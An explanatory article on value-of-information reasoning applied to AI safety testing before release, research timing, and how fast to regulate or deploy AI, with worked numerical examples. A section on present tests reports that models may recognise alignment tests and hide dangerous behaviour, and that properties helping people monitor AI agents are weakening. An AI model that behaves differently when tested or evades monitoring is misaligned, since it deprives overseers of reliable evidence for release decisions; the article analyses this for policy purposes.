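# Value of information arguments about AI: safety research before deployment and waiting before regulating

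## How to calculate what information is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected result of deciding after learning something, minus the expected result of deciding now. A map, for example, is worth something to a driver only if it might change which road they take. Doctors use the calculation to decide whether to do a biopsy, and oil companies use it to decide whether to drill a test well. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people use it to argue that developers should study a model's safety before releasing it, because finding out early costs little compared with a disaster. Others use it to argue that governments should wait for evidence before they regulate, because a rule written without it may well be the wrong one. Both arguments use the same calculation, but with different numbers and different assumptions about where the evidence will come from.

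The usual method of calculation comes from *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University. Howard started by criticizing information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon's measure depends only on how probable an event is. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever depends on the result. In Howard's own example, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. A person making a decision needs to know how much better they will do for having heard the message. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of this subject to before Howard, at least as far back as David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

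To write the idea down, let p(s) be the probability that the decision-maker gives to each state of the world s before any evidence arrives (the prior), and u(a, s) the result of taking action a in that state. Someone deciding now takes the action with the best average result. Someone who will learn the truth for certain can take the best action in each state separately, and can therefore expect the average of those bests:

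value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

A real test gives a result e that is only a clue to s. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, p(s | e), the probability of each state once the result is in, and the decision-maker then acts on that:

value of a test = Σₑ p(e) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Ponssard (1974) points out in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* that this figure is also the most anyone should pay for the test if utility is linear in money. The figure cannot exceed the value of perfect information, but it can be well below it. In a textbook example that Ponssard uses, perfect information is worth 70 and the experiment is worth 25.25.

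### Howard's bidding problem

Howard applied the method to a firm bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The firm doesn't know its cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It also doesn't know the lowest rival bid, which is independent of the cost and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the firm bids b, it wins with probability 1 − b/2 and makes an average profit of b − 1/2 when it wins. Its expected profit is the product of the two, which is greatest at b = 5/4, where it equals 27/96, or about 0.28.

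If a clairvoyant reveals that the cost is c, the firm should bid 1 + c/2, and its expected profit averaged over all values of c is 28/96. The information is worth only 1/96, because it moves the bid only between 1 and 1.5, never far from the 1.25 the firm would have bid anyway. If the clairvoyant instead reveals the rival's bid, the firm can bid just below it when it is above 1/2 (the firm's own average cost) and stay out otherwise. Expected profit is then 54/96, double what it is with no information, so knowing the rival's bid is worth 27/96.

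Learning both facts raises expected profit by 29/96, to 56/96, though the separate values add up to only 28/96. Once the firm knows the rival's bid, learning its own cost is worth 2/96, twice what it was worth alone, because the firm can now turn down jobs on which undercutting the rival would lose money and take some low-cost jobs it would have passed up. Economists call such pieces of information complements. Others are substitutes, which are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, like two surveys that ask the same people the same question. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) builds a general theory of both cases on Howard's premise that a signal gets its value from the decision it serves. So if an argument gives each study in a list its own value, those values have no meaningful total until someone specifies what the decision-maker will already know.

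### A decision about release

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks its new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing the model yields +100 if it is safe and −2,000 if it is dangerous, while holding it back yields 0. Without further evidence, the expected result of release is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, so the developer holds the model back and gets 0. The two options are equal when the probability of danger is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. Most of what follows depends on whether the developer's estimate ends up above or below that threshold.

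With perfect information, the developer releases the model in the 90% of cases where it is safe and holds it back in the rest, for an expected result of 90. Without that information it would get 0, so perfect information is worth 90, and no test of this model can be worth more.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The probability that the model is safe and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that it is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 0.02/0.83, or about 2.4%, and the developer releases it. If the model is flagged, that probability rises to about 47%, and the developer holds it back. The expected result, and so the value of the test, is 0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 41.

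A test with the same false alarms that catches only 50% of dangerous models is worth nothing. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 5.8%, which is still above the threshold, so the developer would hold after either a pass or a flag. The test carries information in Shannon's sense, but it never changes what the developer does. The break-even catch rate is 59.5%, and each percentage point above that adds 2 to the test's value. Catch rates for real tests of AI models are seldom known this precisely.

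Tests can also be complements. If the developer runs two of these 50% tests and their errors are independent, a dangerous model passes both only a quarter of the time. Two passes then lower the probability of danger to 3.3%, and the developer releases the model. Together the tests are worth 22.9, although either one alone is worth zero. If both tests miss the same models, the pair is also worth zero.

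For a developer that starts at 2%, releasing without testing has an expected result of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 58, so the developer releases by default. With the 80% test, the expected result rises to 80.2, so the test is worth 22.2.

| Prior probability of danger | Choice without evidence | Perfect information | Test catching 80% | Test catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold (0) | 90 | 41 | 0 |
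| 2% | Release (58) | 40 | 22.2 | 10.2 |

The test's value comes from a different source in each row. At a prior of 10%, all of it comes from releasing safe models. At 2%, it comes from stopping dangerous ones, which avoids 32 in losses, less 9.8 for safe models held back by mistake. Evidence can therefore justify releasing a model as well as holding it back, and an argument for holding because "we could learn more" is incomplete without the prior. The weak 50% test is worth nothing to the more worried developer but 10.2 to the more confident one, because a flag is enough to change the confident developer's decision.

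Raising the stakes can make an imperfect test worthless. If the disaster is ten times worse, at −20,000, and the prior stays at 10%, the value of the 80% test drops to zero, because the developer would no longer release the system even after a pass. The test would need a catch rate of about 96% before a pass could justify release, though perfect information is still worth 90.

Information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. Waiting for information reduces its net value, as does spending money to get it. The delay mainly hurts those who would otherwise have gone ahead. Suppose a safe model earns its 100 at 10 a month for ten months, until a successor replaces it. For the developer at 2%, a two-month test gains only 4.6 over releasing at once, and a three-month test is worse than no test. The developer at 10% would not have released without a test, so a three-month test still leaves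 it 16.7 better off.

### Free evidence, and why rivals spoil the theorem

If costs are ignored, the value of information can be zero but, for a single decision-maker, never negative. The best-known proof is in the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 note *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), the note was prompted by a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. He had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on many facts about the race to one based on few, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good showed that someone who makes a free observation before acting has an expected utility at least as high as someone who acts straight away. The proof compares the two terms in the formula for a test. An informed chooser can pick a different action after each result, or ignore the result and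 do the same thing every time, so the average of the maxima cannot be lower than the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only if one action is best whatever the result. Frank Ramsey had already proved something similar in a manuscript that stayed in an archive until 1986, and Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses a geometrical view of the value of information. Evidence spreads a belief out into several possible posteriors, whose average must equal the prior. For the developer at 10% with the 80% test, the probability of danger falls to 2.4% in 83% of cases and rises to 47% in the other 17%, which averages to 10%. On a graph of the best achievable result against the probability of danger, the line slopes down from 100, reaches zero at 4.8% and stays flat from there.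 Because the line bends only upwards, spreading the belief out can raise the expected result but never lower it. The gain is zero when all the posteriors land on the same straight stretch, as happened with the 50% test. The averaging condition is also a useful check on the prior, since a developer who fully expects research to show that the model is safe should have started with a lower probability of danger.

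Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free, that the decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action, and that looking does not change the payoffs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives an everyday case where looking does change them: a reader who finds out who the murderer is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography has spoiled the novel. In a stranger case, a reliable predictor fills two boxes according to whether they expect the chooser to look out of the window at the weather, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. Someone who thinks the two predictions equally likely, and does not look, takes the white box and can expect $1. Looking is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so someone who looks switches to the black box, which by their original probabilities has an expected payoff of only 50 cents.

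Rivals who react are much more common than predictors of this kind. If a firm is going to see its competitor's factory before it decides how large to build its own, the competitor has a reason to build a big one and leave the firm a small share of the market. The firm might have done better choosing without seeing the competitor's factory. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that, generically, every game can have a negative marginal value of information unless one restricts in advance how the game may change.

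*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies the point to AI with a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. In a race between two teams, with capabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, each team might consider the other's success as bad as a catastrophe. The model's formulas then give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, one third if each knows only its own, and five twelfths if both teams know both capabilities. The risk is highest in the last case because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

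This result depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. When capabilities are public in this model, rivals who learn that they are neck and neck become reckless, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. The second effect is stronger unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race, so public information is usually safer than private information. Both models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities, not the value of knowing whether one's own system is dangerous, although a published test result may also reveal some information about capabilities.

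### Learning by acting, and keeping a choice open

In the release example, the developer learned first and acted afterwards. Often the only way to learn about an option is to take it, so you have to choose between acting to learn how good the options are and taking the one that now looks best. This is called the explore–exploit tradeoff. Suppose one slot machine always pays 60 cents, while another pays either 30 or 80 cents every time, with even odds on which. With one play left, the familiar machine is better, because it pays 60 cents and the unknown one pays an expected 55. With two plays left, it is better to try the unknown machine and then play whichever is better, which pays an expected $1.25 against $1.20 for playing the familiar machine twice, and this advantage grows with the number of plays left.

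Waiting can have value when a choice is irreversible, meaning that it would be impossible or very expensive to undo if evidence later showed it was wrong. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached the same result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Suppose that flooding a valley for a dam will turn out to be worth either +50 or −30, with even odds. Building now has an expected value of 10. If a year's study would reveal which outcome to expect, a planner who waits would build only in the good case, for an expected value of 25. The difference of 15 is the option value of waiting, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known, and waiting is right if the loss from a year's delay is smaller than that. There would be no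 such gain if the planner could drain the valley again for nothing, or if building the dam were the only way to find out what it was worth.

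## Judging whether safety research should come before deployment

People may want a developer to do more safety research before releasing a model to get evidence that changes the release decision, methods that make the model safer, or a better idea of which further research to fund. The first and third count as value of information because they are valuable for changing a later choice. A safer training method helps even if nobody learns anything from it, because it makes the model itself safer.

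People who argue for research often add these benefits together, which can overstate the total. The worried developer in the release example, who put the chance of danger at 10%, gained 41 from the 80% test. A training method that was sure to cut the chance of danger to 2% would be worth 58 to the same developer, because releasing would become the better choice even without a test. Having both is worth 80.2, less than the sum of 99, because the test's 41 came entirely from releasing safe models, which the method already allows. In practice, using the method also requires information, because somebody has to check that it worked.

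### Askell's drug trial

*The Moral Value of Information*, a 2017 talk by the philosopher Amanda Askell, makes the best-known argument that people undervalue information when they try to do good. Her audience was effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time. Askell was responding to a worry from the charity evaluator GiveWell that expected value calculations reward wild guesses, since a high enough guess beats a carefully measured benefit. Many people conclude that when two options have the same expected value, a donor should prefer the one with more evidence behind it. Askell argues that the donor should prefer the one with less evidence, because its estimate is more likely to change with further evidence.

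Askell calls an estimate resilient if its holder expects new evidence to change it very little. For example, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% both for an untested coin and for a coin that has landed heads half the time in a million tosses. If each coin then lands heads five times in a row, someone who began by thinking every possible bias of the untested coin equally likely should raise their estimate for that coin to about 86%, while the estimate for the other coin stays at 50%.

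In Askell's main example, doctors cannot tell two diseases apart. Drug A adds ten years of life for patients with one disease and does nothing for those with the other, and Drug B does the reverse. Each drug therefore gives an expected five years for $100, and both have been tested in many trials. Drug C is new, costs the same and works on both diseases, but it is equally likely to add two years or ten. Its expected benefit is six years, so a doctor who goes by expected value prescribes it.

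A $5,000 trial would show whether Drug C adds ten years or two. If it adds ten, the doctor keeps prescribing it. If it adds two, the doctor switches to A or B, and each later patient gains three years. With a 50% chance of switching, the trial is worth an average of 1.5 years per later patient. Another trial of A or B would be worth almost nothing.

The published article based on the talk puts the break-even point at 2,000 patients, but its figures give 200. The $5,000 would otherwise buy 50 treatments with Drug C, or 300 expected years of life, and the trial gains 1.5 expected years per patient, so it breaks even at 200 patients. With 2,000 patients, it would gain ten times as many years as the treatments would. This error makes Askell's argument look weaker than it is.

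Uncertainty alone doesn't make a trial worthwhile. If Drug C added either 5.5 years or 6.5, a trial would still change the estimate, but C would beat A and B whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing. The trial also has to be possible to run. Estimates of the danger from future AI systems are extremely uncertain, but no $5,000 experiment would settle them.

The condition that the expected values are equal also matters a good deal. Askell (2019) grants in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* that someone who starts out sceptical may need substantial positive evidence before an intervention looks much better than doing nothing. A research proposal with little evidence behind it will therefore often start with a lower expected value, and the value of what people learn from it has to make up the difference.

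Askell sums up a donor's choices as "explore, exploit or evade", where evading means putting the money elsewhere or waiting. A donor could give the same $100 to a charity that works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) to reduce the risk, to see how well the charity does, or to help humanity survive long enough to find out which causes matter most. A donor with the last motive wants more time to learn, as do many people who call for safety research before deployment.

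Other effective altruists argued that exploration becomes more valuable as the money it can redirect grows. By one rough count from around 2016, the movement was spending less than $10 million a year on research into where to give, while one funder, Open Philanthropy, expected to give away about $100 million that year. One reply was that a randomized trial big enough to change a funder's mind can cost tens of millions of dollars, so it makes sense only if hundreds of millions depend on the result. Both arguments use the same calculation as the drug example, with dollars in place of patients.

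### Whether to do the research now or later

Even if research is worth doing, it may be worth more later. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed the timing of such work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that the further ahead people look, the harder it is to see which work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

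Some kinds of early work don't have this problem. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. The same is true of training people, raising money and recruiting others, and Ord thought such work could easily be worth ten times as much if done early. Some research also has to go through a long series of stages that each depend on the one before, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He also allowed that some specialist research might have to come early to show whether a risk is credible at all. In the terms used above, that research would be valuable because it shows what else to fund.

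When Ord was writing, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 or 2050 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, which was 25 to 35 years away. A developer testing a finished model does not have to guess what the threat will look like. The argument for delay is therefore much stronger against broad research programmes on distant systems than against tests of a model that is about to go on sale.

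The economist Robin Hanson has made a more general case for waiting. He argues that people should be strongly tempted to wait if they will know a lot more later and if resources saved today will buy a lot more then. He makes an exception for a scenario in which one small group's AI improves so fast that there is hardly any warning. He would also have a few people keep watch in any case. He thinks that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it and much less on how long the work takes. Critics answered that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast as one. They also expected that once the danger was obvious, money would be plentiful but qualified researchers would be scarce.

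Waiting for a signal makes sense only if a signal will come and people will act on it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI would give no such signal. He pointed to a 1968 experiment in which smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In his view, a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected that advances in AI would always be open to dispute, like smoke under a door. He added that even insiders are bad at judging how close a technology is. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

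The disagreement is largely about how likely a usable warning is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work done now is worth 1 and that the same work done later, with the threat in plain view, is worth 10, but only if a warning comes in time and people heed it. Waiting is then better if the chance of such a warning is above 10%, a low threshold that favours Hanson. If the chance is 30%, waiting has an expected value of 3. If using a tenth of the resources now to watch for signs raised the chance to 40%, the expected value would rise to 3.6 (0.9 × 0.4 × 10). This supports Hanson's exception for a few people who keep watch, and suggests that perhaps more than a few should. But if Yudkowsky is right, watching may not raise the chance by much, because the difficulty is getting people to agree on what they have seen.

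### A model in which nobody knows how well safety research works

All these arguments take for granted that safety research, whenever it happens, will achieve something. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. In the model, a lab divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard, roughly the chance per month that it happens, is

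hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the lab's best model, h(F) is the danger of running a model that capable, and k(F) is the danger of each further step up. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 to it halves the hazard.

The regulator promises that the hazard will never go above about 4.9% a month across three leading companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than twelve months late, so that a rival does not catch up. Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

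Safety research has to cut the final model's hazard about 57-fold, or by 5.8 halvings, to keep it under the ceiling. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research by fitting it to the forecasting group's judgments. At that productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, including the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as estimated, no rule can keep the hazard under the ceiling within the permitted delay.

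One policy that can keep them devotes all computing power to safety for a year and then follows the original development path. By then computing power has quadrupled, so development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years.

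A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a policy that takes less from customers, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start and 39% of computing power for customers after that. Customers then lose only 4.1% over five years, and the risk at the fitted productivity is again 8%. Their loss falls even if safety research gets no better, because the policy has to work at the lowest productivity the regulator cannot exclude, and ruling out lower values raises that minimum.

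However, if productivity is at the fitted value, the policy that sacrifices more service value would have left a risk of only 2%. The other policy therefore saves about nine points of service value but adds six percentage points of risk. Gan does not convert one into the other. The fall in lost service value from 13% to 4.1% is also not a value of information in Howard's sense, because the regulator in the model has only a lower bound on productivity, with no probabilities. Calculating a value of information would require a probability for each level of productivity and a rate of exchange between lost services and catastrophe.

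Learning that safety research is unproductive could matter just as much. If the research achieved nothing, a rule that reserved minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer running dangerous models.

Gan's model also estimates how the timing of a year's pause for safety research affects total risk. Under its basic assumptions, pausing right at the start reduces the risk most, from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, the risk is lowest when the pause starts in the tenth month. Waiting until then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once, so waiting helps only slightly even under conditions that suit Hanson's argument.

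Gan calls these magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The 75% comes from the forecasting group's worked example, while surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10%. The fitted productivity comes from the group's view that outside risk assessors with the power to cap risk could cut the 75% to about 40%, which Gan treats as equivalent to a year's pause. Gan also assumes that knowledge gained on early models protects later ones in full. If half of it is lost as models improve, the year-long policy needs research to be more productive than the fitted value.

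Learning how safety research works is much less valuable if the regulator faces a different decision. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the regulator fixes shares of computing power in advance to reduce risk as much as possible within a limit on lost services. The regulator then loses little by committing to the shares before anyone knows how safety research works, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

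### Whether present tests can change a decision

Test results can justify a release only if a dangerous model would have produced different ones. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

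If that doubt is justified, the report might have looked much the same for a dangerous model, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. The case for release then depends on the prior estimate, and a prior based on limited capability gets weaker with each new model. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

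METR received much more private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Informed people could still disagree about whether the models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

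Models may also behave differently because they know they are in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this evaluation awareness in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Anthropic's report lists it as possibly more common than the company believes. AISI's December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a new model, tested before its release, very often considered that it might be in an alignment test. The technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

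These findings make the catch rate uncertain, though they do not prove that the tests fail, since a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. That uncertainty can be enough to make a test worthless. Suppose the worried developer's test catches 80% of dangerous models if they act normally during the test and 30% if they hide their dangerous behavior, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. The average catch rate is 55%, below the 59.5% that the developer needs, so a pass cannot justify release. Running more tests of the same kind will not help much if a model that recognizes one also recognizes the others.

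A study that established which catch rate is correct would be worth 20.5 to this developer, because it would have a 50% chance of showing that the test is worth 41. The developer could also try to make the test harder to recognize. AISI has built a tool for this that simulates the settings in which people really use a model.

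## Judging how fast to deploy while still learning

Some harms appear only when large numbers of people use a technology, so testing before release will not reveal them. A government or developer may therefore have to decide how widely to deploy AI while the evidence is still coming in. The right speed depends largely on whether that evidence arrives with time or laboratory work, however few people use the technology (learning by waiting), or only through deployment (learning by use). It also depends on whether people can undo the deployment if it turns out to be harmful. Economists have reached quite different conclusions about AI by making different assumptions on these two points.

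### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology, so each year without one is mild good news. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, Bayes' theorem gives

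dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their main example, μ starts at 20%. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to count lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, the expected wait is 20 years (λ = 0.05). μ falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

When a disaster strikes, each sector that uses the new technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back. A sector should adopt once the gain from using the technology now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

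αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it does there after a disaster. μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

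Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good, the old one improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

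The better technology should take longer to deploy because the damage it could do grows along with it. Twenty years in, for a sector where damage would be twice output, switching at the lower growth rate gains 0.13 a year against an expected loss of 0.27, with everything measured in years of the old technology's output. At the higher rate, the gain is 0.43 and the expected loss is 1.61, so the gain roughly triples while the loss grows about sixfold. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at 3.8% forever has a present value of 500 at a 4% discount rate, compared with 71 if it grows at 2.6%.

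Delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefit when growth is fast. The first ten years account for only 2% of the benefit's present value if it grows at 3.8%, compared with 13% at the lower rate. The sector in this example should adopt in about year 29 if growth is slow and year 37 if it is fast.

This doesn't hold at every stage. With these numbers, adoption of the faster-growing technology starts in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one, and stays ahead until about year 22, when each is used in roughly 7% of sectors. The result also requires large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

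The exact dates deserve little weight. Much of the 60-year figure comes from setting growth at 3.8%, just below the 4% discount rate, and the model breaks down if growth reaches the discount rate, because the future then has infinite value. The argument for adopting the technology more slowly than the market would is more robust. Firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. In one version of the example, where a firm's own damage is the square root of society's, firms finish adopting after about 30 or 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks lower.

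Their case for waiting still depends on the assumption that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They also grant that people might learn something from using the technology in a few sectors, but leave that question to later work.

### When evidence comes from use

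Gans (2025) uses a two-period model to study that question in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. In each period, society chooses a level of AI use between none and full. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the level of use in that period, so 30% use gives a 30% chance.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 5, and the chance that AI is harmful is 15%. Results in the second period count 90% as much as those in the first. One period of full use has an expected result of 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.25. If society could learn nothing, it would use AI fully in both periods, for an expected total of 0.475.

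If society can undo deployment, it should start with full use, which brings 0.25 and reveals whether AI is harmful. Society then keeps AI only in the 85% of cases where it is safe, which adds 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The total is 1.015, of which the information contributes 0.54.

If society cannot undo deployment, full use reveals the harm too late to avoid it, and no use reveals nothing. With first-period use of x, the expected total is

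0.25(x + 0.9) + 0.54x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of what society learns. It depends on the chance of discovering harm, x, and on how much use society can still hold back, 1 − x. That value is highest at 50% use, but the benefit of using AI in the meantime raises the best level to 73%.

Now suppose that a free laboratory study will show by the second period whether AI is harmful. If society can undo deployment, it should still use AI fully at once and withdraw it if the study finds harm. If society cannot undo deployment, it should wait, because each unit of early use gains 0.25 but adds an expected loss of 0.54 from being unable to withdraw harmful AI.

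| How society learns | Can it undo deployment? | Best level of use in the first period | Expected result | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | 100% | 1.015 | 0.540 |
| By use | No | 73% | 0.514 | 0.039 |
| Laboratory study | Yes | 100% | 1.015 | 0.540 |
| Laboratory study | No | 0% | 0.765 | 0.290 |

These figures are rederived from the model's assumptions because Gans's January 2024 manuscript has algebra errors. For the case where society learns by using AI and cannot reverse deployment, the manuscript's formula gives a best level of deployment above 100%, but the correct level is 73%. If society can reverse deployment, it should deploy under the manuscript's formula when the probability of harm is at most 1.9/4.1, or 46%. The correct limit is 1.9/5.9, or 32%.

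Even the corrected threshold is well above 20%, the highest probability of harm at which society would deploy if it could learn nothing. Learning by use can therefore justify deploying a technology that looks harmful on average, even when deployment cannot be reversed. At a 22% chance of harm, society should start with about 44% use and expand if no harm appears. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If the damage were 50 instead of 5, society should deploy only if the chance of harm were below 3.7%, even if it could reverse the deployment.

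*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, which published the paper, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" when only real-world use can reveal the harms. In this example, that conclusion is right only if society can undo deployment.

The kind of learning that applies probably varies from one harm to another. Gans thinks laboratory evidence is most useful where laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as in drug testing, and less useful where AI interacts with human behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in the short term but have much broader effects once in general use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn".

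But learning by use doesn't have to involve everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which quotes Altman's remark, studies beta tests, in which a developer first releases a product to a limited group. In its model, the first users add the most to the chance of learning something. If use by 10% of the population were enough to settle the question in the example with no way back, the expected result would be 0.736, nearly as good as the laboratory's 0.765. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case. In a 2024 article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans also recommended small-scale experiments over a pause.

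A small trial can miss harms that depend on scale, such as effects on an election, or that take years to appear. Guerreiro and colleagues partly allow for this, since their trials reduce uncertainty without removing it. They propose that a regulator either permit immediate release or require a trial and use its results to decide whether the product goes on general sale.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

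*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning as time passes and learning as a firm scales up its technology. The two can interact, as when a side effect shows up only after many people have used a product for years. In the model, the firm cannot scale back down and knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

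They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm may go slower than that path but not faster. Applied loosely to Gans's example where learning comes from use and deployment can't be reversed, the cap would start at 73%. It would rise to 100% if no harm surfaced and stay at 73% if harm did.

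Their first theorem is that no other system of caps and taxes gives society a better worst case, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can do no better than choose the path directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that path would deliver. The rest of the proof shows that the cap never delivers less. A firm stays below the cap only when it expects to gain by holding back, perhaps because it has private bad news. If the news is bad enough to slow down a firm that likes risk, society should want to slow down too.

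Their second theorem shows that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, if the technology has a finite number of levels. The others use the same cap but add taxes or subsidies, and at some point the regulator could do better by changing those.

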